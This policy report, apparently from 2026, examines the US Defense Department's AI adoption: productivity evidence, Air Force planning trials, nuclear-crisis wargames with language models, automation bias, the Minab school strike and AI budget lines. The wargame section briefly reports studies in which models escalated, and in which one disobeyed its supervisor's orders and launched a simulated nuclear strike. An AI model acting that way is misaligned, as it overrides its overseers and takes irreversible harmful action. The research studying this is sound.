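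The UK Department for Business and Trade (2025) tested Copilot on government work and reported the results in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*. Most of the staff who tried Copilot liked it, but the department found no robust evidence that it had made them more productive. In a small set of observed tasks, people with Copilot summarized reports faster and better than people without it. They made slides faster but worse, and were slower and less accurate at analyzing data in Excel. The staff were not assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence than the other two studies. Still, the results varied by task, which is a good reason to doubt any single figure for "AI productivity".

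People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) found that the programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. The slowdown itself is weak evidence about GenAI.mil today, because programming is different from staff work and the tools have improved enormously since then. The mistaken belief is more relevant, because nearly all the department's evidence comes from people's own impressions.

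In METR's February 2026 follow-up, by contrast, programmers from the first study now seemed to take about 18 percent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because many programmers had stopped submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI.

All these trials used older models than those now on GenAI.mil, so the benefits today could be greater. Current models make fewer mistakes and can handle longer tasks. But as Stanley found with Maven, a better model saves little time if the office keeps working the same way.

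### A test that would settle it

The department could test within a few months whether GenAI.mil improves staff work. It could pick five or six common products, such as congressional reports, award citations, contract documents and annexes to orders, and decide at random whether staff may use GenAI.mil for each new one. It would record the total hours from the request to the final approval, including the time supervisors spend on corrections. Experienced reviewers would then grade the finished products and count serious errors without knowing which products involved AI.

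The trial would not have to be large. Suppose the time for a product has a standard deviation of half its average, which is a lot of variation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent saving at the usual level of significance, the department would need this many products in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 392

That is fewer than 800 in total for each kind of product, from a workforce with half a million heavy users. If the true saving were close to the 97.5 percent in Michael's example, a few dozen would be enough. Products that many offices write, such as award citations, would reach 800 quickly. For corps orders, which never would, the department would have to rely on careful comparisons of a few cases.

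Some staff would object to working without a tool they rely on, and METR's experience suggests that persuading them will get harder every month. The CDAO could instead fill training places from the waiting list by lottery and compare the people who got in with those still waiting, without taking access away from anyone. The same approach would work for the GenAI.mil task force, which cannot visit every unit at once. These comparisons would measure the value of the training or the visit, not of the site itself, but that may be more useful now that almost everyone has a login.

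The trial should also track how people use the hours they save. Glassman said that less drudge work would give service members more time for training, but they might spend that time writing more memos. A unit's training records could show whether training time increased.

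## Do faster decisions mean better decisions?

Stanley told Congress in May that AI can sift through large datasets "faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone", but gave no error rates. Few critics dispute the speed, but many doubt that accuracy has kept up.

The public evidence is mixed. In Air Force trials, the best AI tool planned much faster than military crews and made fewer mistakes. In Iran, a headquarters using AI to work unusually fast struck a school.

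### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the Air Force held three rounds of a trial called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in Las Vegas. In each round, software developers built tools for one part of managing a battle and worked with military crews. *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* (Edwards, 2025) described the first round as a chance to develop prototypes. The Air Force published direct comparisons between AI and people for the second and third rounds.

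| | Second round, summer 2025 | Third round, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match an aircraft and a weapon to a target | Plan a whole course of action |
| People | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans sound |
| AI | About 8 seconds for 10 options | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans sound |
| Known weakness | Some options would not have worked | Staff simulated the weather by hand |

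In the second round, developers watched crews choose weapons without AI, then wrote software to help them. Crews with the software competed against crews without it. The speed figures come from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said some of the software's options were not viable. For example, it might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds that would block the sensor's view.

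Joint Base San Antonio gave a more favorable account, saying the software was as accurate as people after two weeks of development. Both accounts could be right, since people also propose plans that would fail.

The number of options is harder to interpret. The general's figures show that the software produced about three times as many options as the crews, but Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports 30 times more. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes, three times as long as the crews without AI took for the whole job, so extra options help only if the software also ranks them well.

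The third round had the strongest results for AI. Its problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the organizers saw no hallucinations and that the best tool's plans were sound about twice as often as people's.

This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The Air Force did not publish scores for the other tools, so an average tool may have done much worse. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew.

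Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives other reasons for caution. The organizers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, which people often forgot under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written material into a form its software could use.

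None of the tools was ready for real operations. Drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. The third round also did not fully test how the software handled weather, which had caused trouble in the second round.

Even so, the trial is good evidence that speed and quality can improve together. It suggests that AI helps most when a problem involves many facts and those facts are correct and organized. The trial was also fairly realistic in using unfamiliar problems and stressed junior staff, both of which are common in war.

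The Air Force held another round in July 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes tools that recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action. Henley (2026) wrote that working with such tools can "significantly accelerate the joint kill chain", which is again mainly a claim about speed.

### Language models in simulated crises

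Experts can usually judge whether a weapon suits a target, but judging whether a country should escalate a crisis is much harder. Researchers have also tested language models on escalation, mostly with invented nuclear confrontations. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a model could influence that decision if a staff officer uses it to draft the options.

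In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes that study and a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which tested 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and in some simulations a model disobeyed its supervisor's orders and launched a nuclear strike.

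In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

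In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every match against another model, and it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time. In games with a deadline, it used them every time. A team that tested the model only without deadlines could have concluded that it was safe to use under time pressure.

The samples are small, however. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, and GPT-5.2's 17 percent is one appearance out of six. The deadlines also came with different stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario.

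Jensen and colleagues used a much larger and simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of actions. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese systems. Each model answered every question five times, for about 380,000 responses.

In scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. They recommended nuclear threats more often, 8 to 22 percent of the time depending on the model. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

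GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies and looks far more dangerous in Payne's. One reason is that a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. A model with a 2 percent chance of using one on each turn would use it at least once in about 20 percent of 11-turn games, the average length of games with a deadline. That is still far below 100 percent, so repetition cannot explain the whole difference. Payne's models were also trying to beat an opponent, while those in the larger study were recommending a single action.

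The studies therefore don't show that newer models are reliably more cautious or more aggressive than older ones. The studies used different tests, and the way a researcher sets up the question seems to matter at least as much as the model's age. Language can matter too. Some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

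The most useful result for a military staff is how often the models changed their answers. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees one confident answer and can't tell that the next might be different. Asking five times takes only a little longer and is one way to use a model's speed to improve a decision. But the runs can agree on an unwise answer. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

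Neither study compares the models with people facing the same choices, and people escalate too. According to Payne, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but those models are now old. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives models the same briefings and options that people received in crisis exercises, a design that could show whether newer models are also more aggressive than people.

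### How readily officers follow bad advice

The department's answer to unreliable models is to have a person make the final decision. That protects against mistakes only if the person notices them. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports what it describes as the first direct experiment on this with a military group. In May 2025, the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

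Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser, which the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, then suggested an answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and people could change their minds.

On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those are percentages of all trials, including ones in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and skill.

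This is encouraging for the department, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds, they were right 77 percent of the time, while the public was right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing lose little by accepting advice. The researchers still found a gap between the groups after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably does not explain all of it.

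Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Trusting tested systems more is sensible in real life, but in this experiment the label had no connection to whether the advice was right. Cuts to the department's testing staff could make officers' trust in tested systems dangerous, because that trust is justified only if the tests are real.

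Kahn and colleagues also found the opposite problem, reporting that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about the same as the public's 45.1 percent. The cadets' figure is probably much too high. The paper says it counts only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easy pictures each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should have been about 524 easy trials with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to count cadets who already agreed with the AI and kept their correct answer as rejecting its advice.

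The experiment could not test what happens when a machine fails to give a warning. A person who expects software to flag problems may assume everything is fine when it flags none, and that kind of mistake matters for Maven. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. As Maven improves, people may therefore find its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

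### What investigators have found in Iran

The best-documented mistake of Operation Epic Fury is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. Most of the dead were children, and counts range from just over 150 to 182, a figure KEYT attributes to Iranian state media.

The department has not published its findings. According to KEYT, investigators gave them to Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, in April, and an official said the delay was because failures that went back years needed further investigation. AP (2026) noted in July that there was still no final accounting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the findings remained unreleased on 26 November. The public record therefore consists mostly of what unnamed officials have told journalists, and different officials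 may want to blame different people or systems.

#### The data

Nearly every account starts with outdated data. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible, and that nobody could yet explain why staff had not double-checked the information. Futurism, quoting the Times, reported that Central Command officers had worked out the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list.

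The fullest later account is a September Bloomberg investigation, which Erfan (2026) summarizes in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. US databases listed the whole compound as a military site. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the naval base next door, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a similar account from the Los Angeles Times.

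#### The model

None of these reports shows that an AI model identified the school as a military building. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that its sources blamed people. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had checked, according to TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*, but the department has not answered publicly.

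The headline on Erfan's article is therefore too strong. In the Bloomberg account, officials listed "overreliance" on AI as one cause among several. Staff used Maven to build and check target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do in this case. The West Point experiment could not measure that kind of mistake. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The company later added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed.

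#### The human review

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the department's platform for developing targets.

This is hard to reconcile with the report that Maven raised no alarm. The platform may not have been Maven, or the software may have warned that a file was old without detecting that it conflicted with newer images. Engineers can add a missing warning, but if officers ignored the warnings they already had, adding more may not help.

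There were also fewer people to object. According to Erfan's summary, Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no specialist in that field reviewed the Minab site before the strike. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department also developed an AI assistant to speed up this work.

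If these accounts are accurate, the data was already bad and weak review failed to catch it. AI most likely contributed by letting staff work faster than they could check the data, and by giving some of them the impression that the software was checking it too. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old data as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require no matter how fast decisions are made.

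Legal writers disagree about how much AI matters here. A Lawfare piece argues that the real problem is a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, with or without AI. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues, in effect, that AI amplifies the flaws a process already has. Simple arithmetic shows that both can be true.

### An illustration: 50 reviewers and a longer list

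Suppose a headquarters has 50 people who review proposed targets, each working a 12-hour shift. Together they have 36,000 minutes a day for this work. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran, and according to a book on Project Maven cited by Kane and Chaudhry, the program has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day.

| | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
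| Time for each target | 36 minutes | About 7 minutes |
| Mistaken strikes if 1% get through | 10 | 50 |
| Mistaken strikes if 2% get through | 20 | 100 |
| Error rate that gives 10 mistakes | 1% | 0.2% |
| Reviewers needed for 36 minutes each | 50 | 250 |

At a constant error rate, five times as many targets bring five times as many mistakes. If the shorter reviews also double the error rate from 1 to 2 percent, mistakes rise tenfold, from 10 to 100. To keep them at 10, the headquarters would have to cut its error rate to 0.2 percent while spending a fifth of the time on each target.

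The result depends most on the number of reviewers staying the same. With 250 people, each target would again get 36 minutes of review. The table also leaves out breaks and targets that need more than one reviewer, so the real times would be shorter.

Another assumption is that a faster headquarters strikes more targets in total. With a fixed list of 13,000 targets and a constant error rate of 1 percent, it would make 130 mistakes whether it finished in 38 days or a year. Speed would add mistakes only if it made each review worse or encouraged commanders to lengthen the list.

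Reviewers can check fixed sites before a war starts. But according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg report, the order for an extensive assault on Iran came in the last days of February, which left staff much less time to finalize targets than in earlier wars.

### What faster preparation could buy

Supporters of AI can reply that slow decisions also kill people, such as soldiers under attack who die waiting for someone to approve air support. A fair comparison has to include these deaths as well as those from mistaken strikes.

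People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress. Those on board would have survived if the crew had trusted the system more.

The Minab case also partly supports this reply. The analyst's warning sat in the wrong system for more than six years, so the old process left plenty of time to correct the error, but nobody did. Software that compared every entry in the target database with recent satellite images might have found the school long before the war. People could then have examined the few sites that had changed.

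Faster preparation can also leave more time to think. Suppose reviewers spend 30 of the 36 minutes in the illustration collecting images and filling in forms, leaving six for judgment. If AI cuts the preparation to one minute, they have 35 minutes to think about each target at 1,000 targets a day. At 5,000 a day, they would still have about six. A Canadian officer in the third DASH round similarly told Henley that AI could free up time for "the human aspects of warfare".

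The savings in staff could be just as valuable. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which a 20-person team using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If commanders moved one in ten of the people this frees into reviewing targets, they would gain about 198 reviewers, almost exactly the 200 extra that the hypothetical headquarters needs.

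All of this depends on commanders using the saved time and staff for checking. In Iran they seem to have used much of that capacity to strike more targets, while the department cut the team that protected civilians. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing targets was "exceedingly small" and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

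O'Connor writes that by July, Central Command's chief had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November. This weakens the claim that faster decisions were enough to win, but it does not show that individual decisions got worse, because a war can go badly for many reasons unrelated to targeting.

### The records that would settle it

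Larry Lewis, who has advised the government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is not whether a human or a machine decides but whether anyone checks the result afterwards. A useful record of each strike in Iran would show:

- what the AI recommended, and how old its data was;
- how long a person spent reviewing the recommendation;
- whether that person changed it, and why;
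- what the weapon actually hit, according to someone outside the targeting team.

With these records, analysts could compare error rates for quick and slow reviews of similar targets. Suppose 1 percent of the strikes approved after slow reviews were mistakes. The department would need records of about 4,700 strikes with a new AI check and 4,700 without it to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 0.5 percent. The 13,000 strikes in Iran would be enough if the records exist, but Turse reports that the department scrapped a records database as it cut its civilian-protection staff.

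The department would also need to record failures caused by delay, including launchers that escaped and troops who waited too long for help, because otherwise slow decisions would look safer than they are.

An exercise could answer part of the question without waiting for another war. Organizers would mix false targets, such as a school on the site of an old barracks, into lists of real ones. They would randomly assign teams to work with or without AI, at 1,000 or 5,000 targets a day, and count how many false targets each team caught. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 80 percent would require about 200 false targets in each group. Only some of the false targets' files should contain a warning, to show whether officers read warnings and whether they treat the absence of one as approval.

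## What the reported funding figures cover

The department has not said what it is paying the eight companies under the May agreements, as WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* notes. Some agreements may not involve payment yet, since a company can agree to terms before receiving orders.

Without that information, news coverage has quoted much larger numbers. WinBuzzer cites $961.6 billion and $33.7 billion alongside the agreements, and The Next Web cites $54.6 billion and $13.4 billion in an article about GenAI.mil. Budget documents and specialist reports show that most of this money is for drones, research or the military as a whole, so none of these figures is the price of a language model.

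### The $200 million contracts

The best-known contract figure is the "up to $200 million" in each of the four contracts that the CDAO awarded to AI companies in July 2025. That is the most the department can pay under the contract as written. The government commits money in smaller amounts as it orders work, and pays when the company delivers. If the CDAO ordered only one $5 million pilot from a company, the company would earn $5 million, though reporters could still describe the contract as a $200 million one.

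The four ceilings add up to $800 million, which is more than the CDAO seems to have had available. Its main development budget line, Alpha-1, covers work with generative AI companies, among other things. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, a page on a commercial site that compiles budget data, lists $53.3 million for the line in fiscal year 2025 and a request of $582.6 million for 2026. The CDAO may have used other funds too, but the companies probably received far less than $800 million in the first year. Anthropic, one of the four, will probably never receive whatever remained under its ceiling when the department banned it.

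### The drone money

In June 2025 the department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reported that the request was the first to show autonomy as a separate category. About 90 percent of the total was for vehicles, with $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for boats, $734 million for underwater vehicles and $210 million for ground vehicles. GenAI.mil opened six months after the request.

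The $54.6 billion is a request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and other autonomous systems, for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, called the group "a pathfinder" that looks for the best technology and works on integrating it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

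All but $1 billion of the request appears in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which divides it into five parts:

- $16.9 billion to buy autonomous vehicles for air, land and sea;
- $14.4 billion for defenses against enemy drones at more than 250 sites;
- $13.5 billion for a supply network that can keep autonomous systems running under attack;
- $4.5 billion for software and testing that let them work together;
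- $4.3 billion for training, exercises and staff.

None of the five parts funds an office chatbot. The software for cooperation, which accounts for about 8 percent of the money, is the closest to AI.

#### Did spending quadruple?

The $54.6 billion is for one office, while the $13.4 billion is for a category that covers the whole department, so the two figures do not show a fourfold rise. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the $13.4 billion scattered across hundreds of programs. The office had only $225.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

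The closest match to the older category is a $54.0 billion total in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), for autonomous and remotely operated systems on land, at sea and in the air. This total is nearly the same size as the group's request, but it leaves out the $14.4 billion for defenses against drones and includes vehicles that other offices buy.

| What is compared | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
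|---|---|---|---|
| The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $225.9 million | $54.6 billion | About 240 times as much |
| Autonomous systems across the department | $13.4 billion requested | $54.0 billion | About 4 times as much |
| The same, without the new drone program | $13.4 billion requested | $14.8 billion | About 10% more |

The fourfold rise is therefore roughly right for autonomous systems, though partly by coincidence. Nearly all of the increase comes from $39.2 billion that the department describes as a "multi-year investment", so spending in any one year would rise less. The last row was calculated by subtraction, and the department may have changed what it counts between the two years.

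### The $961.6 billion and the $33.7 billion

The $961.6 billion was the Department of Defense's entire budget request for 2026, including pay, fuel and aircraft carriers. It combines $848.3 billion for the regular budget with $113.3 billion in one-time money, both listed in the department's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview*. The figure was out of date by May 2026, when Congress had provided about $1.01 trillion for 2026 and the department had asked for $1.45 trillion for 2027.

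WinBuzzer describes the $33.7 billion as money for "science, technology and autonomous systems". No budget document found so far contains that total. It may combine the $13.4 billion for autonomy with funding for science and technology research. That would leave $20.3 billion for research, which is plausible because the department spent $18.7 billion on it in 2025. If so, the figure includes work on batteries, new materials and many other things besides AI.

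### The lines that do pay for AI

The 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for the systems that connect commanders with their forces. This is the best single figure for the strategy, though it still covers far more than GenAI.mil or the May agreements.

| Part of the request | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| Putting AI into existing systems and office work | $6.8 billion |
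| Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting data | $2.3 billion |
| AI research and development | $2.2 billion |
| Remainder, not itemized | $1.2 billion |

#### Data centers and classified cloud

Almost four-fifths of the request is for infrastructure. Officials use the name "AI Arsenal" for two different amounts, so some reports give $46 billion and others about $30 billion. The smaller amount, $29.5 billion, is for building secure data centers at several sites and filling them with chips and supercomputers, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026). The remaining $16.5 billion of the larger amount would go to DISA, the department's network agency, with $4.2 billion for equipment and $12.3 billion for operations.

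The department does not give a separate total for classified cloud services. Some of DISA's operations money may pay for them, because the infrastructure plan includes facilities that contractors own and run. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle could earn more from that work than model makers do from licenses, but the published budget lines do not list suppliers.

#### Maven

PubKGroup's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027*, summarizing a DefenseScoop report, puts the request for wider access to Maven at more than $1.5 billion. That would be about $30,000 for each of the 50,000 users Stanley counted in May, but the actual cost per user should be lower because the money is meant to add users.

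Palantir was not one of the eight companies in the May agreements. The Maven request might cover some use of those companies' models inside Palantir's software, but it does not show how much the companies would receive.

#### GenAI.mil and the CDAO

GenAI.mil has no separate funding figure. The Overview Book names it as an example of what the $58.5 billion supports, and GovCIO Media's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization* quotes a promise of "continued support" without an amount.

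The Alpha-1 line provides a rough check because its planned activities for 2026 included buying generative AI models for use on several networks. If the CDAO had spent the whole $582.6 million request on licenses for 3 million people, it would have paid about $194 per person, or $16 a month. But the line also funds data labeling, testing tools and cloud services for military commands overseas, so the CDAO is probably paying much less than $16 a month per person unless it has another source of money for licenses.

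Funding for Alpha-1 appears to have grown elevenfold in a year, but some of the increase may be money moved from elsewhere. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* shows that the department requested nothing for an older CDAO line in 2026.

For 2027, the department wants to add $500 million to Alpha-1 for the pace-setting projects. It says the money would pay for AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. Those uses do not closely match the seven projects, and the request does not break down the money by project.

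#### Testing

Funding for the independent testing office would fall from $336.1 million in 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027, according to the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026). Within that total, live-fire testing, which shows how weapons and vehicles perform under realistic attack, would drop from $108.1 million to $11.0 million.

The department requested about $520 for AI and command systems for every dollar it requested for this office, which tests weapons of all kinds. In the Overview Book, the department also promises resources for evaluating AI tools "in real time", so the AI programs' budgets may include some testing money, but the book gives no amount.

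### The two sources named in the strategy

Hegseth's January memo named two extra sources of money, the 2025 reconciliation law and the Joint Acceleration Reserve.

In July 2025, Congress passed the law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the law's defense funding at about $152 billion, while Gledhill's *What You Need to Know about Pentagon and Military-Related Spending* (2025) puts it at $156 billion. Most of the money went to weapons. Janes reported that a $15 billion portion covered AI along with low-cost weapons, factory improvements and other technologies.

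This money is "mandatory", meaning that Congress provides it outside the annual spending bills that fund the regular, "discretionary" budget. Mandatory money gives the department flexibility but is harder for outsiders to track. According to the Congressional Research Service, annual spending acts normally come with a statement that ties the money to specific budget lines, but the 2025 law did not.

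Gledhill criticizes the law for breaking with precedent, since reconciliation bills rarely contain much military money. Washington Technology's *How drone warfare fares in the 2026 budget* (2025) reported that much of the drone spending planned for 2026 already depended on the law's one-time funding.

In his memo, Hegseth gives no amount for the Joint Acceleration Reserve and describes it only as an expanded "budget withhold". This probably means that senior officials hold back part of the money meant for the armed services and give it to faster-moving projects. If so, the reserve moves existing money rather than adding to the total. A project funded this way might never appear under its own name in a budget request, which could be one reason the pace-setting projects are hard to trace.

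### What Congress has done with the 2027 request

The department asked for $1.1 trillion in discretionary money and $350 billion in mandatory money. The mandatory part requires a new reconciliation bill. The table shows where the two largest technology requests stood on 3 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

| | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | AI Arsenal data centers |
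|---|---|---|
| Requested in the regular budget | $1.0 billion | None |
| Requested through reconciliation | $53.6 billion | $29.5 billion |
| Authorized in the House bill | $1.0 billion | None |
| Authorized in the Senate committee's bill | $1.0 billion | None |
| Approved by the House Appropriations Committee | $1.0 billion | None |
| Enacted | None | None |

The AI Arsenal entries are blank because the department left the data centers out of the regular budget, so the committees had nothing to approve or cut. The blanks do not mean that legislators rejected the project. The rest of the $46.0 billion for infrastructure and the extra $500 million for the pace-setting projects also depend on reconciliation.

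As of 3 September, Congress had not enacted the defense authorization act or the defense spending act for 2027. No public record found up to early December shows that Congress passed a second reconciliation bill with the $350 billion.

Hurst defended the choice at a briefing in April, saying the department had used mandatory money for one-time increases and wanted more flexibility over when to commit it. When reporters asked about the risk, he replied, "We wouldn't ask for money if we didn't want it", MeriTalk reported. A data center fits his description of a one-time cost better than salaries do.

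Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, was not persuaded and told Air Force officials that he would put "priority needs" in the base budget or in a supplemental request, which seeks money outside the normal budget cycle. A Senate committee's bill would restrict money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and for Hegseth's travel, until the department delivers reports that earlier laws required.

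If the reconciliation bill fails, the department would lose at least $46.0 billion of its $58.5 billion AI request. The loss would probably affect Maven and GenAI.mil less at first, because the mandatory request does not list either by name. But Stanley was already worried about a shortage of computing power, and without the new data centers both programs would have to rely on company-owned capacity for longer.

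### Is the department getting a bargain?

Officials argue that private investment lets the department buy cheaply what it could never afford to build. Stanley said companies spent at least $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, which is about nine times the department's whole infrastructure request. AI companies develop a model once and spread the cost over all their customers, so the department pays only a small share.

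This is a good argument for buying models, but it is less helpful for judging the AI Arsenal because the department wants to own much of that infrastructure. An official gave a different reason in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, saying central purchasing would "maximize federal buying power". The department currently buys chips in small, separate batches, so it could well get better prices by combining its orders.

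The data centers will keep costing money after they are built, because they need electricity and staff and their chips will become outdated within a few years. The budget line that would pay for the AI Arsenal has about $1.2 billion planned for all its programs from 2028 through 2031, or 4 percent of the $29.5 billion requested for 2027. Other lines may cover the running costs, but the department has not published a total for the life of the project.

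#### The risk of low first prices

Skeptics also worry that a supplier could charge very little for licenses at first, wait until staff depend on its product, and raise the price at renewal. If the price rose to $20 a month per person, licenses for 3 million people would cost $720 million a year, more than the entire Alpha-1 request for 2026. Licenses for only the half million people who use GenAI.mil almost daily would cost $120 million a year.

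There is no public evidence that any of the eight companies plans to do this. GenAI.mil is also partly protected, because Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok do many of the same things and the department could drop the most expensive one. That protection will weaken as staff build agents and store procedures that work in only one product. The risk is greater with Maven, because the department has no ready substitute for Palantir's software.

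The department could settle much of this argument by publishing a few figures:

- how much it has ordered from each company, and how much it has paid, under the 2025 contracts and the May agreements;
- the price for each user or amount of use, when that price expires, and any limit on later increases;
- a separate budget line for GenAI.mil, divided into licenses, computing and support;
- the cost of moving agents and stored work to another supplier;
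- the expected cost of running the AI Arsenal and replacing its chips over ten years.

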